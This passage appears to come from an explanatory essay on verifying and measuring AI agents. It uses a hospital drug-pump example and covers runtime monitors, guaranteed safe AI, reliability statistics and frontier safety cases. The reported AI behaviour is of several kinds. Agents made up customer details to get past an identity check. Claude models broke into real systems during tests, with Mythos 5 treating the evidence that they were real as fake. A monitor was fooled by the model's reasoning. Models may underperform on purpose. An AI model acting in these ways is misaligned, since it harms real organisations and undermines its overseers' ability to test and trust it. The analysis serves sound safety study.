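The theorem follows in one step, because only one instruction in the program sends an order, and it runs only when *r* ≤ *M*. The theorem would still hold if the hospital switched to another language model, or if someone tricked the agent with instructions hidden in a patient's notes. Like the always-zero limiter, a check that rejected every order would satisfy the theorem, so the hospital should ask for a second theorem stating that the check sends every order with *r* ≤ *M*.

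Suppose Mr Reed's maximum is 100 millilitres an hour and his doctor currently wants him to have 20. Mrs Cole, in the next bed, has a maximum of 80. Much can still go wrong without making the theorem false.

| What goes wrong | Why the theorem is still true | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders 60 for Mr Reed, three times what his doctor wants | 60 is below 100 | Compare *r* with the doctor's current rate as well |
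| The agent puts Mrs Cole's number on Mr Reed's order, and she gets his drug | 20 is below 80 | Reject any drug that is not on the patient's prescription |
| The agent writes that a doctor approved an increase, and the nurse believes it, but no doctor did | The theorem doesn't cover explanations | Show the nurse the doctor's own entry beside the order |
| The agent finds a maintenance password in a file and changes the pump's rate directly | The check never sent that order | Remove every other route from the agent to the pump |

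The extra rules for the dose and the drug only compare entries in a database, so engineers could add them to the check and prove a stronger theorem. That theorem would still depend on the entries being right.

No such rule exists for misleading explanations, since even a true sentence can mislead. The hospital can reduce the danger by letting nurses see the original records, but this depends on the nurses choosing to look at them.

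Formal methods can do more to secure the other route to the pump. The pump could accept only orders signed with a secret key that the check holds, and a verified kernel such as seL4 could keep the agent from reading the key. The hospital would then have to trust the kernel's hardware and the staff who look after the key. Security specialists rank this kind of work highly. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts which areas of AI security mattered most. Permission frameworks for agents came third and formal verification of security properties came ninth.

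### What 38 studies found

Researchers have built many checks of this kind for real agents. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) searched six databases in late May 2026 and reviewed 38 studies on writing rules for agents, verifying that their plans follow the rules, and enforcing the rules while the agents act.

One reviewer chose the survey's studies. Three of the survey's authors later repeated the search and largely agreed about what to include, but they found only 13 of the original 38 studies, along with 11 relevant ones the survey had missed. The survey also grades the evidence for nine main claims in the field. Two have moderate support and seven have the lowest grade, usually because they rest on a single study in a narrow setting. The percentages that follow are therefore best read as results from particular experiments.

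Hospital staff write rules in English, but a verifier needs them in a formal language. The rule "A nurse must confirm before the agent raises the rate" could mean that a nurse has confirmed at some time in the past, in which case a single confirmation on Monday would permit every later increase that week. It could also mean that each increase needs a new confirmation. Both versions can be written as well-formed formulas, and a monitor would enforce either.

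In one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its output was well-formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best model with special training got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do much better. The benchmark also tested planning problems rather than safety rules. Formulas about the order of events are closer to safety rules, and a system in another study got their meaning right between 44% and 86% of the time, depending on how it resolved ambiguities. The gap between well-formed and correct output in the benchmark still suggests that a tool's acceptance of a formula is hardly any evidence that the formula means what the staff intended.

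**Monitoring actions.** Runtime monitoring checks each action just before the agent carries it out. Dantas and colleagues consider it the most mature way to enforce rules. A monitoring system called AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents and took only milliseconds per rule. ProbGuard estimates from past runs how likely an agent is to break a rule soon. It reduced household agents' unsafe behaviour by about 65%, and the agents still completed 80% of their tasks.

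A monitor can't check actions that the agent hasn't proposed yet. If the agent orders 60 for Mr Reed on each of two pumps, a monitor that checks each order separately against the limit of 100 will pass both, although together they give him 120. A better monitor would add up the rates of all his pumps, but it could reject only the second order, because it would have passed the first before the second was proposed.

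Checking a whole plan before it runs avoids this problem but requires the plan to be fixed. The tool AgentProof checked 18 fixed workflows in under a second each and found that 55% broke a rule about where a human has to approve the next step. Most agents, however, decide what to do as they go. Methods that search every possible course of a plan have so far handled only 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task can take hundreds.

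### Safe actions and finished tasks

Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely. The best evidence in the survey comes from a study by Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, who tested two small open-weight models on simulated customer-service tasks with written rules. Their monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule. Even so, in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule. This was mainly because, after a block, the agents invented customer details to get past the identity check, and they invented more when the monitor blocked those attempts too.

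In the hospital, an agent might order 150 for Mr Reed, then 140, then 130. The check could reject each order, leaving him with no drug, and both theorems about the check would still be true.

The 5% figure does not measure the harm done by blocking, because small models fail many such tasks even without a monitor, and a stuck task is usually less dangerous than one that ends in an unsafe action. Nobody has repeated the experiment. On a different benchmark without blocking, even the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following every safety rule, so the difficulty of doing both is not limited to agents with this monitor.

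How a system responds to a blocked action seems to matter a great deal. The Agent-C system makes the model produce a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. Similarly, the hospital could have the check call a nurse after the first rejected order. The hospital would still have to measure how often patients get the right drug over many repeated runs, since neither theorem provides that figure.

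### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

The hospital's check compares numbers in an order and knows nothing about what the drug does to Mr Reed. Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving things about outcomes as well. A "guaranteed safe" AI system, as they define it, has three parts besides the AI:

- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. For the pump, it might describe how quickly patients of different weights absorb and clear the drug.
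- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. For example, the chance that the drug reaches a toxic level in the patient's blood within an hour must be below 1 in a million.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, or another guarantee with a number attached, that the AI's output meets the specification if the world model is right.

If 60 millilitres an hour could be toxic for someone of Mr Reed's weight, the verifier would find no proof and the order would not go through, even though 60 is below his maximum. Nobody needs to understand how the AI works, because the proof is about its output.

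#### Is the world model good enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects, much as Fetzer does, that proofs don't apply to the physical world. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point. The proposal moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world.

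Nora Ammann, who helped write the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be sound without being exact. It can set a limit that the level of a drug in Mr Reed's blood will not exceed, without predicting the level itself. For a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect anyone, so no one needs to simulate a body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. She admits that the full scheme is too hard for now.

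This answer is good where scientists already know reliable limits, as they do for many drugs, but much weaker elsewhere. One critic asked how anybody would set such limits for human psychology, which an agent could exploit by writing a misleading explanation. Ammann herself considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots and a better one for electricity grids and supply chains.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that accurate world models are possible. But the AI could have such a model without people being able to read and check it.

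They do allow for mistakes in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has approved is safe for *n* steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 1,000, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They therefore suggest approving plans for short periods and watching for signs that the model is wrong. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, so monitoring is still useful as a check on the model, contrary to Hatfield-Dodds's view that it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee.

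#### Can anyone write the specification?

The difficulty that prevents proofs about harmful advice also applies to the actions of AI agents. Engineers can replace "harm" with something measurable, but a capable AI may find outputs that satisfy the measure and still cause harm, such as an order for no drug.

Ammann answers that a specification can rule out certain dangerous conditions without describing everything people want. Dalrymple and colleagues add that it is sometimes easier to specify safety for a whole system than for its parts. For example, a rule that a car must not hit anyone is easier to write than a definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Outsiders can also read an explicit specification and object to it. These advantages depend on somebody noticing what the specification leaves out.

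#### Can the verifier keep up?

Proofs about complex physical systems may be too slow or too hard to find. One remedy is to add a simple backup controller, so that the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the AI's next few actions. For a drug pump, the verifier would prove that stopping the flow within five minutes keeps the drug below the toxic level, which is much easier than proving that a whole day's treatment is safe.

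More broadly, Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters use well-understood, closed settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Ammann answers the broader complaint by arguing that many narrow applications could together protect a lot of critical infrastructure. That would be valuable, but it would not settle what to do about a general agent that works outside those settings.

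#### What the research programme has delivered

The main attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI models because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

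Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Ammann now directs the programme. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), reports that £18 million has moved from training models to building open-source tools for modelling and proof. The original plan also sought international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now thinks agreement is less likely to come in time, and the programme has turned first to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

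The thesis presents the toolkit and its demonstrations mostly as goals, and it names no finished AI system that works under all three parts of the 2024 proposal. Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration has therefore not yet been met. The verifier has advanced the most, largely because general AI models can now write proofs. A firewall suits these methods well because its specification concerns data packets, not people. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme now aims to help people read and challenge them.

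## Measuring the reliability of AI agents

A hospital that wants to know how often its AI agent gets a patient the right drug has to run the agent many times and count the successes. Most published figures for agents are average success rates, which leave out much of what the hospital needs to know.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose the hospital tries two agents that draft pump orders. One, the uniform agent, succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of order. The other, the patchy agent, always succeeds on 90% of the kinds of order and always fails on the rest, perhaps because it misreads prescriptions for children. Someone picks a kind of order at random and gives it to each agent eight times.

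| | Uniform agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that all eight attempts succeed | 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% | 90% |
| Chance that at least one attempt succeeds | Almost 100% | 90% |

The two agents perform differently only when they get the same kind of order more than once. On eight randomly chosen orders of different kinds, each agent has about a 43% chance of getting them all right.

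Once the staff discover that the patchy agent fails on children's prescriptions, they can send those to a pharmacist and rely on the agent for the rest. They can't do this with the uniform agent, because it might fail on any order. The uniform agent is better for work that people can check and repeat, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, but dispensing can't be repeated once the drug has reached a patient.

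Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that success over repeated attempts depends on how success rates vary between tasks. For two attempts at a random task,

chance that both succeed = (average success rate)² + variance of the success rate between tasks

An agent's chance of succeeding twice on the same task, averaged over tasks, is the square of its mean success rate plus the variance of that rate across tasks. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for the chance that two programs fail together has the same form. Both agents here have a mean success rate of 0.9. The uniform agent's rate doesn't vary between tasks, so its chance of succeeding twice is 0.81. The patchy agent's rate has a variance of 0.09, which raises its chance to 0.90.

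Real agents fall between these extremes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. Automatic checks compared the final state of the company's databases with the correct one, so an agent also failed if it changed something it shouldn't have. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, and in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks. If it had been equally good at every task, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about 0.03% of them, so it was much more like the patchy agent. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks but every time on only 11%.

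The choice of measure can change which agent looks better. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents five times on each engineering task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%, but GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied more from run to run than any other model's, but these differences cancelled out in the average, so its overall score was the most stable.

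### More runs are not more tasks

A single run of each task can't distinguish the tasks an agent can do reliably from those it got right by luck. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports one set of repeated runs in which 24 tasks succeeded at least once in five attempts, but only 12 succeeded every time.

Repeating the same tasks tells engineers little about new ones, however. If they run each of *T* randomly chosen tasks *N* times, the variance of the average success rate they measure is

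(*B* + *W*/*N*) / *T*

where *B* is the variance of success rates between tasks and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second term. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a standard error, the typical size of the error in the average, of 7.3 percentage points. Anyone who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have reported 2.5 points. In that example, endless further runs would hardly reduce the error, but four times as many tasks would halve it.

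The same mistake can invalidate a zero-failure test. Suppose engineers pick 20 kinds of order at random and run the patchy agent 231 times on each. Those 4,620 runs are slightly more than the test needs for 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that the agent handles all 20 kinds correctly, in which case the engineers would see no failures even though it fails on 1 order in 10 overall.

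### A hundred steps in a row

If an agent's steps fail independently and any mistake ruins the task, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Neither condition is usually true. Mistakes may cluster in difficult tasks. If they all happened in a tenth of the tasks, at a rate of 1 step in 10, the average step would still be 99% reliable, but 90% of the tasks would go perfectly. Agents can also notice and repair their own mistakes, which makes a large difference:

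| Share of mistakes that the agent repairs | Chance of completing 100 steps successfully |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

An agent that fixes nine in ten of its mistakes does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and fixes none. Current agents seem to have plenty of room to improve at recovering from mistakes. Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts by the most visible problem in the record. In 80% of failures, averaged over 14 models, that problem was the agent not recovering from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. The share was 97% for GPT-6 Astra. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the step had worked. The labels are based on the logs and don't prove what caused each failure.

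In another 10% of failures, the agent made the wrong change to the database. Those mistakes are harder to repair because no error message appears. If the hospital's agent puts Mrs Cole's number on Mr Reed's order, the pump will still accept the order.

### Has reliability kept up with capability?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure an agent's reliability separately from its ability to complete tasks. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics.

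| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same actions in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm this could do |

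The metric for consistent outcomes takes the agent's success rate *p* on each task, calculates

(2*p* − 1)²

and averages the results over all tasks. The uniform agent would score 0.64 and the patchy agent 1. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, much as the always-zero limiter satisfied its specification, so the metric is useful only alongside the success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and tasks from τ-bench, which simulate customer service at an airline. They ran each task five times, reworded each request five ways and deliberately made tools fail. After each task, they asked the agents how confident they were.

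Success rates rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Even the newest models often succeeded at a task in one run and failed in the next. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when someone reworded the request.

Newer models' confidence matched their overall success rate more closely, but on GAIA it was no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. If an agent's confidence is 70% for every order and it gets 70% of them right, its confidence is accurate on average, but a nurse can't use it to decide which orders to check.

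The overall score rose slowly partly because of how it is calculated. Most models were already near the maximum for handling tool failures and format changes, so those parts of the score had little room to rise. Consistency can also fall while an agent improves. If an agent that always failed a task starts succeeding half the time, its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0. The results for individual metrics are therefore more informative than the overall trend, although the τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks.

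Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. They found that recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge these violations, which may have introduced errors.

Studies of later models have found mixed results. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on long sequences of dependent requests to software services. For the leading models, the share of tasks completed in all five runs was 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the average success rate, while for GPT-5.4 mini the gap was 26.3 points. Large gaps are therefore not inevitable, but leading models can still have them. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 19 points over 20 runs.

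### What carries over from reliability engineering

Reliability is traditionally defined as the probability of working without failure for a stated period in stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition doesn't yet suit agents. People disagree about whether a correct answer reached by a forbidden method counts as a failure, nobody has an operational profile for an agent that can visit any website, and the conditions keep changing. They therefore offer their metrics as working measures.

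Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) are more optimistic. They argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that the established methods still apply if engineers reinterpret some of the terms.

| Established method | What changes for an agent |
|---|---|
| Failure rate | Engineers count failures per task-hour or tool call |
| Accelerated testing | Reworded requests, broken tools and malicious web pages replace heat and vibration |
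| Reliability growth | A "repair" may be retraining, a new rule or narrower permissions |
| Combining the reliability of parts | Agents that use the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates is unsafe |

The two positions conflict less for an agent with a narrow job. The hospital can list the kinds of pump order, define what counts as a wrong order and record how often each kind occurs, which it could not do for a general assistant.

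The biggest practical obstacle to measuring an AI agent's reliability is missing records of how much it has been used. Pan and colleagues show why these records matter with data from driverless cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported 224 times that a car left autonomous mode and Zoox reported 58, but Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times Waymo's. Public lists of incidents involving AI agents rarely include anything comparable to mileage, so engineers can use them to find hazards but not to calculate a failure rate.

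### People, updates and graders

A zero-failure test needs an unchanged program, a sound test oracle and demands that represent real use. All three are harder to obtain for an AI agent than for a pump.

Attackers look for inputs that cause failures instead of choosing them at random. Suppose 1 in 10,000 possible wordings of a hidden instruction would make the hospital's agent obey it. A test of 4,603 random wordings has a 63% chance of finding none that works. An attacker who does find one can use it every time, so the failure rate in use depends on how hard people try to cause failures. Rabanser and colleagues excluded attacks from their study for this kind of reason and measured only natural variation and accidental faults. Ordinary users change their behaviour too. After a hundred correct orders, nurses may check the next one less carefully or start giving the agent harder work.

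Agents also change more often than pumps do. Pan and colleagues advise retesting anything that a new model, instruction, tool or document collection could affect. An agent that remembers earlier tasks may behave differently even if nobody updates it. If a computer can judge the results, the hospital could rerun thousands of simulated orders overnight.

Automatic graders make mistakes. Researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong answers in the answer key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Leaving out the flawed tasks raised the agents' success rates and made their confidence look more accurate, because a faulty answer key makes a confident agent with the right answer look overconfident. Grading errors in the agent's favour may be harder to find, because people are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a success.

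### A simulation connected to the real world

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, in which a model has to find secret information on a fictional organisation's computers. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with its partner.

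In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment of four incidents, which involved four models and seven test runs. A search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

The tests assumed that the environment was isolated. In an assurance case, this assumption would be a sideclaim, and engineers could have gathered evidence for it by having a program try to reach an outside address before each run. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed a related problem, in which several of its models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access and it took unauthorised actions.

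Anthropic first attributed its incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the systems they found were part of the exercise. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. Researchers later showed pieces of that evidence, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that the copies recognised 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, compared with the 1% that the model recognised during the incident.

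When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the model acted recklessly and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns from that point.

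The incident also exposed a weakness in monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, but about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A test rig that reads *M* from the limiter's own memory has a similar weakness.

### Behaviour that depends on being tested

In Anthropic's follow-up experiments, harmful behaviour was associated with a model's belief that a situation was fake, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers built simulated versions of the security exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a belief that at least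 part of the situation was fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

These results don't show that the belief caused the harm. The edited records from the real incident suggest that Mythos 5 may have used the belief as an excuse. The percentages are also a poor forecast of behaviour in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right that the situation was simulated.

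Still, a link between belief and behaviour could make test results misleading in either direction. Let *f* be the share of runs in which a model thinks it is in a test, and let *a* and *b* be its failure rates when it does and doesn't think so. The overall failure rate is

*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*

Suppose two models each recognise 90% of tests and mistake 1% of real tasks for tests. The figures are invented.

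| | Failure rate when it suspects a test (*a*) | Failure rate otherwise (*b*) | Result in testing | Result in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless in tests | 30% | 0.1% | 27% | 0.4% |
| Careful in tests | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |

Testing makes the model that is careless in tests look nearly 70 times worse than it is in use, and makes the other model look nine times better than it is. Running the same tests more times would make the results more precise but would not correct these errors.

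More realistic tests help by reducing *f* in testing. But a model can also mistake real work for a test, as Mythos 5 appeared to do. Anthropic suspects that training in simulated environments may bias its models towards assuming they are in a test when they are unsure. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the problem because they never combined conflicting signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Engineers can add that combination, but they also need records from real use, gathered while software outside the model limits what the model can do.

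## Safety cases for frontier AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Nobody can list every task people will give such a model, so developers can't write a safety case that covers every use, as the hospital could for its pump. They usually limit the case to a few catastrophic harms. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that such cases could be useful in both companies' own rules and government regulation.

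A typical top claim is that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Unlike the hospital's claim of fewer than 1 overdose in 500 treatments, this one includes no number, so readers need to know what the developer counts as unacceptable before they can judge the evidence.

### Three lines of argument

*How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) first set out the main lines of argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a given harm, such as an attack on a power grid.

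| Line of argument | What the developer claims | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Even without safeguards, the model can't help anyone carry out the attack | Someone finds a better way to use the model, and it can |
| Control | The model could help, but safeguards stop it | Someone steals the model and runs it without the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could help, but it won't | The model refuses only when it recognises a test |

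The simplest argument is that a model is unable to cause the harm, which makes its intentions irrelevant. In its early sketches of AI safety cases, Anthropic called this probably the cleanest argument for the models of the time, but warned that developers would need other arguments as models improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, so developers can no longer argue that those models are unable to carry out computer attacks. The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds before release, so the incidents provide little evidence about the strength of a control argument.

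### "We tried and could not get it to do this"

An inability argument usually rests on failed attempts. Testers try to make the model do something dangerous, they don't succeed, and the developer concludes that it can't be done. Suppose an assessor initially thinks it equally likely that a model has a certain dangerous ability and that it lacks it. Let *d* be the chance that the testers would find the ability if it were there. After they fail, the probability that the model has it anyway is

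(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*)

This is 33% if *d* is 0.5, 9% if *d* is 0.9 and 1% if *d* is 0.99. The testers would see the same failed attempts in each case, so they can't tell from those attempts alone which figure is right.

The value of *d* may be low because an attacker may have more time than the testers, better tools, or data for training the model further. A run of clean tests on the pump supports an upper bound on how often it fails on typical demands, but a claim of inability concerns the best result anyone could get from the model.

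Testers can also choose the wrong tasks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns that confirmation bias could lead developers to choose tasks on which a model is less likely to reveal its ability. For example, a model might fail a puzzle but still be able to carry out the real attack, if the attack is easier. The paper's checklist for developers also includes the circular argument of designing a test on the assumption that AI systems lack an ability and then citing the result as evidence that they lack it.

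The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers this possible. A person could instruct a model to underperform, or the model could do so to improve its chances of deployment or reduce how closely it is monitored. If there is a 5% chance that a model with the ability would hide it from every test, *d* can't exceed 0.95, and no amount of testing can reduce the remaining doubt below about 5%.

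The problem is growing, at least for abilities that could speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

Developers can do several things to make a failed attempt stronger evidence:

- **Measure *d*.** They can give the testers some models that have the ability but have had training to hide it, without saying which ones. If the testers miss one in ten, *d* is about 0.9 for that kind of hiding. It may be lower for a model that learned to hide the ability in some other way.
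- **Test an easy step that the harm requires.** If an attack depends on finding a weakness in a program, and the model misses even obvious weaknesses, it can't carry out the attack alone. The argument fails if a human partner could do that step.
- **Keep adding effort.** Testers can give the model more computing time, better tools and extra training. If its scores are still rising when they stop, they may simply have run out of budget.
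- **Set an expiry date.** A new tool can give an old model new abilities, so someone has to repeat the tests.

### Where the 22% comes from

No one can test a model for kinds of attack that haven't been invented. Goemans and colleagues' template for cybersecurity safety cases therefore relies partly on a quick response. Its argument is that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, and that no new kind of attack has cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. Relying on past losses assumes that attacks with AI will do damage no faster than earlier ones did.

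Steve Barrett and five co-authors used the seven-day claim to show how confidence passes up through an argument. The claim depends on three conditions, each with its own evidence and sideclaim.

| Condition | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff revise the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
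| The developer takes the model offline within 1 day of the top claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the last column gives about 22%. Barrett and colleagues also assign a confidence of 0.8 to the sideclaim that the three conditions together are enough, which lowers confidence in the seven-day claim to about 17%. Adding up the doubts instead gives a lower limit of zero.

Barrett and colleagues made up the inputs behind the 22% and 17% figures to illustrate the method, so neither figure is an assessment of a real system. Their more useful result is that 95% confidence in the seven-day claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven inputs, if all were equal. They doubt that anyone could be so sure of the inputs, especially those that involve predicting what people will do, such as whether an executive would shut down a profitable product within a day.

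The product rule also assumes that the conditions are independent, though the same team and budget might support all three. The larger problem is the word "every" in the first condition. Some attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks, so that condition is probably false as written. A developer could replace it with a limit on how often monitoring is late, which would be easier to support.

Barrett and colleagues separately collected estimates of the probability that each of eight defeaters is true, but did not use them to reach the 17%. They prompted 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, to play experts such as economists and policy analysts. Each copy gave estimates, was shown the others' answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The resulting estimates were 71% that cyber risks will outpace monitoring and 67% that developers will have reasons not to shut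 a model down.

Ten repetitions of the exercise differed by only a few percentage points, which the researchers count as an advantage over human panels. But the copies are all the same model, so they can agree and still be wrong, like programs that share a fault. Stronger evidence comes from a trial on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, where the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. Unlike those questions, though, most of the defeaters don't have clear answers by a fixed date.

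### One claim from Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Model 2, an internal model it had no plans to release. The part on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, contains eight main claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that Anthropic thinks it would have noticed if a model had a dangerous tendency that affected its behaviour in a wide range of situations. This is a trustworthiness argument with four lines of support.

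| Evidence | What Anthropic infers | Open defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic saw no such misalignment in earlier, less capable models | It is unlikely in new models with similar training | Models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow |
| When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice | Ordinary training is somewhat unlikely to have produced it unnoticed | Misalignment that arises by accident may be less obvious |
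| Anthropic saw no such behaviour during the new models' training | That training is somewhat unlikely to have produced it | A model may be better at hiding its behaviour than Anthropic believes |
| The finished models showed no such misalignment in Anthropic's tests | It is unlikely | Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes |

Anthropic lists most of these defeaters itself, and acknowledges that its ways of measuring whether a model recognises a test are imperfect.

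None of the four inferences is stronger than "unlikely", but Anthropic combines them to reach "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the four lines of evidence could go wrong only for separate reasons. Suppose each would wrongly clear a misaligned model one time in five. If they are independent, all four would clear it with probability 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the model can deceive its developers well enough to defeat all four. The probability becomes

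0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.052

or about 1 in 19. These figures are invented, but they show why so much depends on another of the eight claims, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". By this Anthropic means the ability to undermine its oversight on purpose. A fifth line of evidence that a deceptive model could also defeat would hardly change the result.

Anthropic also has to notice what is already in its records. In July its staff searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three of the four break-ins into real systems. They had missed some of the relevant records, and found the fourth in August while gathering material for outside reviewers. That break-in dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed in Anthropic's files for about seven months, although a break-in during a security test is not the pervasive misalignment that the claim rules out.

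According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

### Do AI safety cases begin too late?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that people who write about AI safety cases have misunderstood the method they are borrowing. Their argument, published in March, runs roughly as follows:

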